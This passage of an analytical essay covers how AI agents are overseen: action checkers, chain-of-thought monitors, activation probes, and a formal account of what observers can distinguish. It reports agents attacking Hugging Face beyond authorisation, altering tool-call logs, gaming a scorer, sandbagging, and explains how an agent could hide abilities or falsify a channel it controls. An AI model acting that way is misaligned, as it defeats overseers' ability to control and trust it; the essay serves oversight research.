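where *O*<sub>ω</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* given what the agent knows, and *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*o*) is how much the human values that outcome. Neither side can calculate this alone, because each holds only one of the two factors.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to retrieve an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, there is an 80% chance of a fast retrieval worth 500 and a 15% chance of a slightly clumsy one worth 200, for an expected value of +430. If a bracket is failing, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples (−1,000) and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item (−700), for an expected value of −840. The remaining outcomes in both cases are worth 0.

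The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket. The operator cannot read the sensors and believes that there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so for her the expected value is

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49

She would therefore let the retrieval go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her to approve anyway has no reason to ask. It goes ahead with a retrieval it knows is dangerous, although both of them would prefer that it didn't.

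The outcome changes if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then tells the operator that the bracket is failing, and she stops the retrieval. The robot doesn't know her preferences, and gives a 50% chance to her being someone who would want to stop it. With no charge for overseeing, the average gain compared with never asking is

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

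Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop exceeds 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common hazards are. Rarer hazards reduce the protocol's overall value, but not the value of asking once the robot has found one.

An operator who ignores the robot's questions could eventually learn from accidents. In Tong's example, 90% of hazardous retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither happens when the shelf is sound. She would know after one such accident that the shelf is unsound, but oversight was meant to prevent that accident.

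Unlike a governance layer, the game lets the human intervene only when the agent asks, and it gives both the same goal. An agent with other aims might stay silent about a hazard, or ask so often that its questions carry no information. The example still shows how much a missing fact can lower the average payoff. An outside checker that reviewed every retrieval with only the operator's knowledge would also calculate an average of +49 and allow them all. With the sensor readings, it could stop only the hazardous ones and average 0.7 × 430, or +301, before subtracting any penalty for checking.

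Auto mode hides the agent's prose from the checker so that the agent can't talk it into an approval, but this also hides any warning the agent might give. The agent can still ask the user a question, although according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarification. A possible compromise is for the checker to treat the agent's words only as reasons against its action. The checker would pause if the agent wrote that a bracket might be failing, but would ignore an assurance that the shelf was sound. Someone who planted a false warning could then cause delays but could not get an action approved that way.

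### Harm that no single action causes

A checker that judges each action separately can approve every step towards a result that it would have refused as a single action. Twenty orders of $9,000 each comply with a rule that requires human approval above $10,000, yet together they commit $180,000. A running total would catch this, but only if the rule's author had thought to include one.

Auto mode's checker receives earlier tool calls from the session, so it might notice some patterns. Claude Code also counts blocked actions and normally goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. The count helps against an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but not against a harmful series in which the checker allows every step, because only blocked actions are counted.

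Effects can also build up in an agent's memory. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) considers agents that keep notes between tasks and may edit their own standing instructions. Each change can be reasonable, yet together the changes can produce behaviour that nobody authorised. An overseer observes only part of the agent's state, such as its written instructions, logs and behaviour. This becomes a problem when the whole state changes faster than the observable part.

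Tallam illustrated this with a small experiment on an agent built with GPT-4.1-mini. It began with a self-description that called for careful answers. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five ambiguous, high-stakes tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

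(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An overseer who compared only the two self-descriptions would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. The experiment had no control agent that kept the careful self-description throughout while collecting memories from the same users, so the users' preference for speed might have changed the agent's behaviour even without the edit. Either way, the overseer would have to inspect the memories or test the agent's behaviour to discover the change.

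When there are several agents, the evidence may also be divided among their owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the first, the owner can combine the records of every agent. In the other two, interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. In the simulated market collusion described earlier, for example, one firm's decisions reveal little about whether the firms have divided the market, but the results for the whole market can reveal it.

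Auto mode covers part of the first situation. When an agent delegates work to a helper, the checker reviews the task before the helper starts, then each riskier action, and finally the helper's work and report. If the last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached. The checker also reviews messages between agents. These reviews don't give it access to what another organisation's agents are doing.

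### Blocking by consequence when the motive is unknown

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may misjudge what the action affects, a prompt injection may have redirected it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The checker should block the action in all four cases, so it does not have to identify which one applies.

The checker works best when the harm is visible in the tool call and the user's request clearly doesn't cover it. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent requested a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The checker stopped both actions. For the most serious categories, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, Anthropic has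 instructed the checker to refuse even if the user consents. This removes the judgement that caused most of the misses in March, but a user with a legitimate request must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Prompt injection offers a test, because the injected text changes the agent's motive and the checker has not read that text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was 0.09%, less than one attempt in 720, so the result shows very little about what the checker contributed. The same evaluation provides better evidence from OpenAI's coding tool. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when the tool reviewed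 its actions automatically, a reduction of about 70%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so different kinds of work could account for some of the gap.

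A checker that blocks actions by their consequences fails when those consequences depend on a fact it lacks, as with the robot's shelf. It also works poorly when authorised and unauthorised actions have equally serious effects. In Ji and colleagues' test, the checker blocked 13 of 40 harmless service restarts and allowed three of the four dangerous ones. It often refused legitimate restarts of production services, which suggests that it was responding to the system's importance rather than to whether the user had authorised the restart. The falsified patient records described earlier would be even harder to catch, because changing a laboratory value is an ordinary edit and a checker could recognise the falsification only if it knew the true value.

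The reason an agent attempted a blocked action also matters after the block. An agent that misunderstood the request needs the missing information, whereas one redirected by a prompt injection should probably stop. Auto mode cannot tell these cases apart, so in both it returns the refusal and lets the agent look for a safer route until the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended session at that limit because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an unattended agent with no way to request approval now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run.

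## What the agent's reasoning and activations add

Two agents may request the same action for different reasons, and the difference may show in their reasoning. Many current models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a checker can read it. With deeper access, a checker can also examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

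OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The gain depends on which version of the reasoning the checker receives and whether it can recognise a problem there.

### Four tiers of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about a model's reasoning into four tiers, starting with the one closest to the computation. The table's last column adds who usually has access to each tier.

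| Tier | What the observer sees | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations and the causal pathways through them | The developer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| II. Raw reasoning | The full text generated before the answer | The same people, and some outside evaluators by agreement |
| III. Processed reasoning | A summary or a filtered version of that text | Customers of a closed model, if the provider offers it |
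| IV. Explanation for users | The account given in an interface or a report | Anyone who uses the product |

Each step down the table can remove or distort information. Suppose the agent told to "cancel my job" wrote in its raw reasoning that two jobs had similar names and that it would try the closer match. A summary might say only that the agent identified the user's job and cancelled it, which omits the doubt and sounds more confident than the original. Li and colleagues worked only with activations and raw reasoning from open-weight models, so they argue that these losses and distortions can occur but do not measure them.

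A developer's test on raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker would do with summaries. A customer would have to repeat the test on the version of the reasoning that the provider releases.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the action. Li and colleagues count a written step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and this encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable for a given kind of checker if that checker detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. A better checker can therefore make the same reasoning more monitorable without making it more faithful.

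In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give an example of reasoning that is monitorable but not fully faithful. A model doing long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, but a checker that also knows the fact can follow the working and find any mistake. The researchers conclude that faithfulness matters only insofar as it affects monitorability, and that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

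The example works because the agent and the checker both know something the operator doesn't. If the robot in Tong's warehouse left the failing bracket out of its reasoning, a checker reading that reasoning would know no more about the bracket than the operator does.

Faithful reasoning can still be of little use to a checker. An agent might write down exactly how it analysed some code, but the checker might lack the expertise to spot the mistakes. Li and colleagues found something close to this when they asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to look for security flaws in code. Tests on the model's activations gave some evidence, but not full validation, that its written reasoning reflected its computation. A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled 59 of the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and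 a reference answer.

The jury's label exactly matched the human one in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Human reviewers found 34 of the three models' analyses incorrect, and the jury gave only four of those the same label. In one case, all three jurors accepted a model's explanation of an overflow that could not happen because the functions that measured and copied the text stopped at the same character.

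An independent expert given the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels, so the task was possible with that evidence, but the jury barely agreed with either person. Leniency alone does not explain the jury's poor agreement, because it accepted almost no analysis as fully correct when the researchers required quoted evidence from the code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jurors all came from one developer and that newer models would probably do better. They add that once checkers outperform people, agreement with human labels can no longer validate them, and researchers will need other tests, such as running the code to see whether the reported flaw is real.

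### How much reasoning adds to actions

To measure what reasoning contributes, one has to compare a checker that reads it with one that does not. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define this uplift for a monitor that makes the best possible use of its evidence:

δ = α<sub>CoT</sub> − α<sub>Prompt</sub>

Here α<sub>CoT</sub> is the monitor's accuracy when it sees both the prompt and the chain of thought, and α<sub>Prompt</sub> is its accuracy with the prompt alone. An ideal monitor can ignore reasoning that does not help, so its δ cannot be negative. A real monitor can do worse with the extra text, as Anthropic's did when it received the agent's prose together with the tool results. For an agent, the baseline should also include the actions, because a governance layer already sees them. The gain that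 matters to the layer's owner is the monitor's accuracy with actions and reasoning minus its accuracy with actions alone.

That gain can be zero even when a monitor reading the reasoning performs perfectly. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong answers. The model chose the endorsed answer 112 times, including on 48 questions that it had answered correctly without the claim. GPT-5.4 then read the reasoning in 22 cases and correctly judged in every one whether the claim had changed the answer, which it had in half of them. But GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well, so the reasoning added nothing measurable. With only 22 cases, the monitor's true accuracy could also be as low as about 85%.

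OpenAI's evaluation suite covers more kinds of behaviour. Some of its tests change the prompt and ask whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model, while others ask about the process the model followed or a property of the outcome. The score, called g-mean², is the squared geometric mean of the monitor's success rates on positive and negative cases. In its basic form, this equals

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

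A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. One that misses 20% of cases and raises false alarms on 10% scores 0.72.

When a test changes the prompt, the researchers must also establish that the change had an effect. They sample the model repeatedly with and without it and calculate

TE = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the rate of the behaviour with the change and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. If a misleading hint raises the rate of wrong answers from 20% to 50%, the effect is 30 percentage points, and the hint accounts for 60% of the wrong answers given in its presence. A monitor cannot reasonably be expected to find traces of the hint in the rest.

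This correction mattered in an OpenAI test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where monitorability appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, rather than learned to hide its reasoning, so the monitor was being scored on ordinary mistakes that looked like sandbagging by chance. They now split the 30 samples in each condition, using 60% to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, the test yields no reportable score after about 600 training steps, because sandbagging is then too rare to measure how visible it is in the reasoning.

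Guan and colleagues' published results for GPT-5.4 came from a monitor that read only the chain of thought. They measure how informative the reasoning is by itself, but not how many more dangerous actions an existing action checker would catch if it also read the reasoning. OpenAI already monitors reasoning in its internal agent deployments for reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) and other misbehaviour. Comparing judgements of the same actions with and without the reasoning in those deployments would be more useful to the owner of a governance layer.

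### Difficult tasks and long reasoning

A harder task can make reasoning more informative because the agent has to work through the problem in writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025, cited by Li and colleagues) distinguish reasoning that the model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer it has already reached. A model can leave its real grounds out of a rationalisation without affecting the answer, but it is harder for it to leave out a step it needs.

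*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states this as a condition: whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read. The paper proposes measuring whether a person can follow the text, which gives a lower bound on monitorability because a machine may read more. The test does not cover a model that deliberately writes misleading reasoning.

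A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. The models sometimes chose the hinted answer when they reasoned first but not when they answered directly. In these cases, they presumably had not settled on the answer before they began reasoning. The monitorability score for these cases was still below its maximum, so models justifying an answer they had already chosen cannot explain every failure.

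Difficult tasks can also make the agent's reasoning harder to check. The code analyses in Li and colleagues' experiment contained plenty of written reasoning, but the jury couldn't judge it reliably. Reasoning should therefore help most when the task forces the agent to write its plan down and the plan is easy to recognise as harmful. For example, an overseer can easily see the harm in "I will send the passwords to this address", but may miss a subtle error in a long technical argument even when the agent writes it out.

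Longer reasoning may be harder for a model to manipulate. OpenAI tested whether reasoning models could control their chains of thought in ways that make them harder to monitor. The models struggled to do this, even when told they were being monitored. They had even less control when they had to reason for longer and after additional training. But larger models had more control, which is a reason to repeat the test with each generation. OpenAI considers the current risk to monitoring low.

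### What reasoning revealed in the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, is the largest published examination of agents' reasoning after a real incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

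The agents' reasoning helped explain why they took private data that might have contained solutions to their tasks. They already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked. From their actions alone, the obvious explanation would have been that they wanted to steal the answers.

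METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

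The agents' reasoning also helped to establish what they knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found strong evidence, based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Such statements would be valuable to a checker because they rule out an innocent misunderstanding of the task. The investigation does not show how often agents doing legitimate work write similar things, so it gives no false-alarm rate for a checker that looks for them.

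Some of this evidence was available without the chain of thought, because posting a message is an action and many of the messages discussed how to trick the scorer. A checker that read all the messages might have inferred the collective aim, but an individual agent's reasons for joining often appeared only in its chain of thought.

The incident also gives a reason to value the agents' reasoning, which may have been a more reliable record in these transcripts than the log of actions. Agents had altered the record of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no comparable interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

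METR's access was unusually good. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could redact non-public information before publication. METR could not query the research model responsible for most of the activity or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, though it could ask for more data.

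METR was confident that its dataset covered the great majority of the relevant activity, including a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It was less confident in its interpretation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them and could check only a fraction. METR expects that some errors remain and says it is less certain about this incident than about simpler ones. Readers of the public report have less evidence than METR had, because OpenAI limited the raw reasoning excerpts to thirty and METR had to paraphrase others.

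### Omission and training pressure

In the experiment with the expert's endorsement, 73% of the selected reasoning traces mentioned the endorsement, so a checker searching the other 27% for it would have found nothing. Even a mention is weak evidence of what caused the answer, because a trace can mention an expert's opinion without showing how that opinion affected the computation.

Training could make omissions more common. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader can't detect the unmentioned cheating, training rewards it as much as honest success. The developer would then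 see fewer incriminating statements and might wrongly conclude that cheating had declined.

It makes sense to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning, because monitoring depends on it staying informative and readable. However, this policy means the developer gives up a chance to correct a bad plan before it becomes an action. It also covers only direct pressure. Training on actions and final answers could still change the reasoning that leads to them, so OpenAI needs to keep measuring monitorability even if no grader reads the chain of thought.

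OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, and METR thinks this policy may explain why the agents tried to alter the records of their actions but not the records of their reasoning. The agents may have known about the policy, or training may never have given them a reason to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning. METR is not sure of either explanation, and the agents might instead have inferred from the benchmark's documentation that scorers ignore reasoning.

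### Probes on activations

A probe bypasses the written account and looks for a property in the model's activations. Training one takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect examples with and without the property and label them.
2. They run the model on each example and record the activations at one or more of its layers.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the label from those activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
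4. They test the classifier on examples that they withheld from its training.

The usual classifier is linear. It turns a list of activations *h* into a probability:

P(property present) = 1 / [1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *h* + *b*)</sup>]

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the current activations lie along it.

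Li and colleagues trained probes on the 200 code analyses to predict whether the model's full reasoning identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. To get the probes' input, they fed each prompt and the reasoning the model had already written back through the model, and averaged the activations over the first 256 reasoning tokens. The probes' AUROC, the measure used earlier for self-ratings, ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. These values may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best-performing layer using the same cross-validation that produced them.

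Classifiers that read only the text did about as well as the probes. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses written by a different model. A probe can therefore score well by detecting what the model is reading rather than what it is computing. These probes would have added little for an overseer who already had the raw reasoning.

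Changing the activations gives better evidence that the model uses the information. While the model generated new analyses, the researchers replaced the activations' component along the vulnerability probe's direction with its average value. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. Of the 27 analyses that had identified a vulnerability, 13 no longer did. The direction appears to influence the output, but the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.051 and 0.034).

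A negative result from a probe is weaker evidence than a positive one. A probe trained to recognise one property gives no information about others, and a linear probe can miss information that the network represents in a more complicated way. In this experiment, the probe could also miss anything that first affected the activations after the 256th token. Even much better probes would have some limits, which the next section explains.

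Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 100 is dangerous and that a probe misses 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the probe doesn't flag an action, the chance that the action is dangerous falls to about one in 470. That reduction is useful, but calculating it requires a miss rate measured on the same kind of danger. If the agent has never revealed a particular aim, there are no labelled examples from which to measure that rate.

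The search for the cause of the expert's influence met a similar problem. Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct answer returned:

*R* = (*m*<sub>patched</sub> − *m*<sub>hinted</sub>) / (*m*<sub>clean</sub> − *m*<sub>hinted</sub>)

Here *m* is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer over the endorsed one. If *m* is 2 without the endorsement, −1 with it and 0.5 after the copying, the copying has undone half of the endorsement's effect. Seven tests of this kind failed to isolate a compact part of the network that controlled the behaviour, even though the endorsement plainly affected the answers. The endorsement's influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find it.

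### Reading the reasoning without being persuaded by it

Text that reveals an agent's bad plan may also persuade the overseer to accept it. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from auto mode's checker for this reason, and METR's investigation gives some support for the concern. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used for its analysis, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change as innocuous, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the acting agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, so shared tendencies, as well as persuasion, may have contributed to these uncritical readings.

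An owner can reduce this risk by giving the two kinds of evidence to separate checkers. The action checker sees the user's request, the tool call and verified facts about the environment, but none of the agent's prose. The reasoning checker reads the raw chain of thought and looks for warning signs such as an admitted guess or a plan to exceed the user's instructions. It can pause an action the action checker has allowed, but cannot release one the action checker has blocked.

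If the action checker misses 20% of dangerous actions and the reasoning checker catches half of those, the pair misses 10%. If the agent's prose completely persuades the reasoning checker, the miss rate rises back to 20%, but no further. A single checker that weighed both kinds of evidence could miss more than 20%, because a persuasive argument might lead it to approve an action it would otherwise have blocked. However, using separate checkers causes more false alarms. If the action checker blocks 1% of harmless actions and the reasoning checker pauses 2%, the pair may interrupt up to 3%.

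A probe could serve as a further alarm under the same rule. An argument cannot persuade a probe as it might persuade a language model, although the text can still affect the activations. Most customers of closed models could not add a probe because they have no access to the activations.

The developer also has to keep the reasoning checker's verdicts out of training. If a paused action counts as a failure and the developer trains the agent on the outcome, the agent scores higher when its reasoning does not trigger a pause. This gives the agent the same incentive to leave its plan unwritten as grading its chain of thought directly would.

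## Distinctions that no outside observer can draw

A developer can often improve a checker by training it on more cases or rewriting its instructions. Neither helps when a dangerous situation and a harmless one give the checker exactly the same evidence. Let *e*(*s*) be the evidence that a situation *s* produces, where the situation includes the agent's internal state, and let *g* be whatever method turns evidence into a verdict. Then, however sophisticated *g* is,

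if *e*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *e*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), then *g*(*e*(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) = *g*(*e*(*s*<sub>2</sub>))

A checker that decides partly at random does no better. If it blocks with probability *q* on this evidence, it misses the dangerous situation with probability 1 − *q* and blocks the harmless one with probability *q*, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate on the pair add up to 1, as they would if it ignored the evidence.

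An overseer needs different evidence to draw these distinctions, and its position determines whether it can get any. When an agent cancels a job, the tool call looks the same whether or not the user meant that job, but the overseer could ask the user. An aim that the agent has never acted on or written about is harder to check, because an overseer that sees only behaviour has no record of it to request.

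*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests may not establish an agent's alignment, meaning how far its aims match what people intended. If the agent behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, a finite set of results may fit several accounts of its aims that predict different behaviour elsewhere. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that some possible accounts predict the same results on every test but different behaviour outside tests. This assumption is plausible for a large language model, but it doesn't show that any particular model behaves differently outside tests.

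### Observers as partitions

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, develops the basic point into a theory of what one agent can establish about another. Its proofs are short and use standard mathematics, so the main doubt is whether its assumptions fit real agents.

The theory starts with a set of possible inputs. Two inputs are in the same cell if an observer cannot tell them apart. Every input belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells form a partition. One observer is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often neither is sharper, because each separates some pairs that the other does not.

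Suppose an agent asks to delete one of four folders:

| | Backed up | Not backed up |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own folder | *a* | *b* |
| A colleague's folder | *c* | *d* |

The overseer's monitor looks up a folder's owner but not its backups, so it cannot distinguish *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. If the company allows only the deletion of *a*, the monitor cannot apply the policy, because it must either allow both *a* and *b* or block both.

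Mahran's central lemma is that perception bounds judgement. It rests on the axiom that an observer's behaviour depends on an input only through what the observer perceives, and that nothing carries over from earlier inputs. If the observer perceives two inputs identically, then anything it computes from its perception is the same for both, including a verdict, an alarm or a report about itself.

### What a test can show about an agent

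The overseer may also want to know which distinctions the agent can draw. Mahran analyses this with an "echo test", in which the overseer sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. If *a* and *b* have the same owner, an overseer that sees only the owner would accept either one as a reply to *a*.

An agent that can tell all four folders apart can still present itself as one that sees only the owner:

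1. It identifies the folder it has received.
2. It works out which of the overseer's cells contains that folder.
3. It replies with one fixed member of the cell, say *a* for the first cell and *c* for the second.

An agent that knew nothing about backups could give the same replies, so no test of those replies can distinguish the two agents.

An agent that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot imitate one that can. Suppose the agent sees only whether a folder has a backup, so folders *a* and *c* look identical to it. It must give the same reply to both, but the overseer accepts only *a* or *b* as a reply to *a*, and only *c* or *d* as a reply to *c*. If the overseer tests both, the agent fails at least once. An overseer who tests only *a* and *b* might never notice, so detection is certain only if the overseer tests every input.

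Passing a test shows that an agent can draw at least the distinctions the test requires, but it may be able to draw others. Pressing the agent harder does not raise this minimum, but an overseer that can draw finer distinctions can. An agent may also fail on purpose, so the overseer can infer from a failure that the agent lacks a distinction only by assuming that it tried to pass.

In Mahran's example, the inputs are twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer. An agent that secretly reads the reasoning as well can pass all twenty tests by always returning a valid solution with the right final answer. An honest agent that mistakes every 8 for a 3 fails. A detector that treated failure as a sign of concealment would therefore flag the honest agent and miss the one that secretly reads the reasoning.

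A judge who also reads the reasoning applies a stricter standard. If the concealing agent keeps giving the same replies, it now fails on the ten flawed solutions. But an agent that cannot read the reasoning fails on the same ten, so the overseer still cannot tell whether an agent is hiding the ability or lacks it.

### Blind spots

An agent cannot discover its blind spots on its own. If two inputs, *a* and *b*, look the same to it, its report about itself will be the same whichever one it receives. Showing it both together might help, since the pair is a new input that the agent may perceive differently. Otherwise it has to learn from an observer that distinguishes them, and even then it learns only that the observer treats them differently, not that the observer is right.

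An overseer also cannot tell from a pass whether its own perception is too coarse for the task. A more perceptive overseer could check it, but that overseer would need checking too.

If an agent chooses its answers strategically, asking it which inputs it can tell apart adds nothing to testing it. When the agent falsely claims that it can distinguish two inputs, an overseer that can distinguish them itself can refute the claim by testing the agent on both. The overseer cannot refute a false claim of inability, because the agent can behave exactly as if it were unable to tell the inputs apart.

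Reading the agent's activations reduces this problem without removing it. The linear probes described earlier compute a single number, *w* · *h* + *b*, from a list of activations *h*. If *v* is any change perpendicular to *w*, then

*w* · (*h* + *v*) + *b* = *w* · *h* + *b*

so the probe gives the same reading before and after the change. With 4,096 activations, it ignores 4,095 of the 4,096 independent directions in which they could vary. A different reading proves that the activations differ, but the same reading doesn't prove that they are the same. More probes would cover more directions, and a negative result would show that a distinction is absent from those activations only if the probes together lost none of the information in them.

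### When another monitor adds something

A second monitor for the folders checks backups but not owners, so its cells are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. The overseer's own monitor separates *a* from *c* and *b* from *d*, the second separates *a* from *b* and *c* from *d*, and both separate *a* from *d* and *b* from *c*. Together they separate all six pairs, so their combined cells are {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*} and {*d*}, and the overseer can now apply the policy that allows only *a*.

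Two inputs remain indistinguishable to a group of monitors only if every monitor merges them. Adding a monitor therefore lets the group distinguish more inputs if and only if the new monitor separates a pair that all the existing ones merge. A third monitor that looked up the owner in another database would not separate any new pair of folders. Neither would one with the cells {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*}, although it would separate new pairs if added to either of the first two monitors alone.

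This criterion concerns which distinctions are available to the group, not how well its members use them. Two monitors that receive the same facts can make different mistakes, so the measured correlation between their errors still matters. Averaging repeated verdicts from one model can also reduce its random errors, though this adds no new distinctions.

### What an agent can hide through a channel it controls

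Suppose the overseer relies on the agent's report to learn whether a folder has a backup, but learns who owns the folder from a record that the agent cannot change. The agent is about to delete *b*, which has no backup. If the agent reports that a backup exists, the overseer concludes that the folder is *a*, and nothing contradicts this. The agent cannot make *b* look like *c*, because the record shows that *b* has a different owner.

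Mahran proves in general that an agent controlling one source can make situation *s* look like situation *s*′ exactly when every source outside its control gives the same reading for both and the source it controls gives different readings. Here the agent can hide the difference between *a* and *b*, and between *c* and *d*. If the storage provider also reported directly whether each folder had a backup, the agent could hide neither difference.

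This protection works only if the overseer compares the sources and rejects any combination of readings that no real situation could produce, and if the agent has no influence over the other sources. Even a log may fail the second condition, as the altered tool-call records in the Hugging Face incident showed. A further explanation from the agent is not an independent source, since the agent writes that too.

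### Where the theory may not fit

Mahran assumes that the agent has no memory between tests. A language model nearly meets this assumption when each test starts a new conversation, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks does not. Memory weakens the guarantee that exhaustive probing exposes a missing distinction, because an agent that cannot tell *a* from *c* might still answer them differently because one came later, and pass by guessing the pattern. Even when agents have memory, a series of tests gives the overseer no evidence to tell two of them apart if their replies are identical throughout.

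The theory also treats perception as exact, whereas real perception is noisy and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent cannot tell *a* from *c*, and a fraction λ of its replies would be acceptable for *a*. At most 1 − λ would be acceptable for *c*, so the chance of passing both tests is at most

λ(1 − λ) ≤ 1/4

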